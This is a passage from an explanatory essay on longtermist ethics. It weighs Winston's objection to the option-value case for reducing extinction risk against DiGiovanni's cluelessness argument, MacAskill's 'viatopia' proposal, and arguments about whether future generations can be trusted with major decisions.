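
A June 2025 post on "unawareness", part of a series by DiGiovanni, also linked to Winston's post. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restated the series' argument a year later and invited criticism. The argument is about whether anyone can tell which actions improve the long-run future. Much of an action's eventual effect may depend on possibilities nobody has thought of yet, and past discoveries have often changed whether a plan looked good or bad. This undermines confidence that leaving the decision to our descendants will turn out well. It is equally a problem for Winston's own recommendation, because work to prevent s-risks could also backfire in ways nobody foresees.

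### The best current defence

The most promising defence of option value drops the assumption that survival is enough. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argued against aiming for a particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could make today's mistakes permanent. He prefers to aim for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions after careful thought. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) add in *Beyond existential risk* that people can substantially influence the long-run future by affecting which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in.

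This answers much of Winston's objection, because it treats the ability and motivation to change course as goals. In the example above, raising the chance of stopping the terrible future from 1 to 11 per cent would add 0.3, while raising the chance of stopping the bad one from 90 to 100 per cent would add only 0.1. Someone who values options therefore has good reason to care about the worst cases. But the defence no longer supports prioritising extinction risk, and its practical advice is close to Winston's.

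A defence of survival in particular has to show that later generations would often use the option well. One critic of DiGiovanni's work compares leaving decisions to them with trusting an expert, because a patient can have good reason to leave a decision to a doctor without knowing what the doctor will decide. The critic accepts that the comparison holds only if later generations deserve that trust. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly think the option is worth more to people who are unsure which moral view is right but optimistic about future decision-makers, and worth little to people who mainly fear that those decision-makers won't be altruistic.

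Winston's reply is also weaker for futures that are terrible by mistake. A well-meaning civilisation might run vast numbers of digital workers for centuries without realising that they suffer. Its people could stop, and would want to once they understood, so they would need time to learn. If half of the terrible futures in the example were mistakes that people corrected early, the option would add about 2.4 instead of 0.93. Gloor, Brauner and Grosse-Holz all expect most of the harm to come from futures that compassionate people don't control, but none of them has much direct evidence for this.
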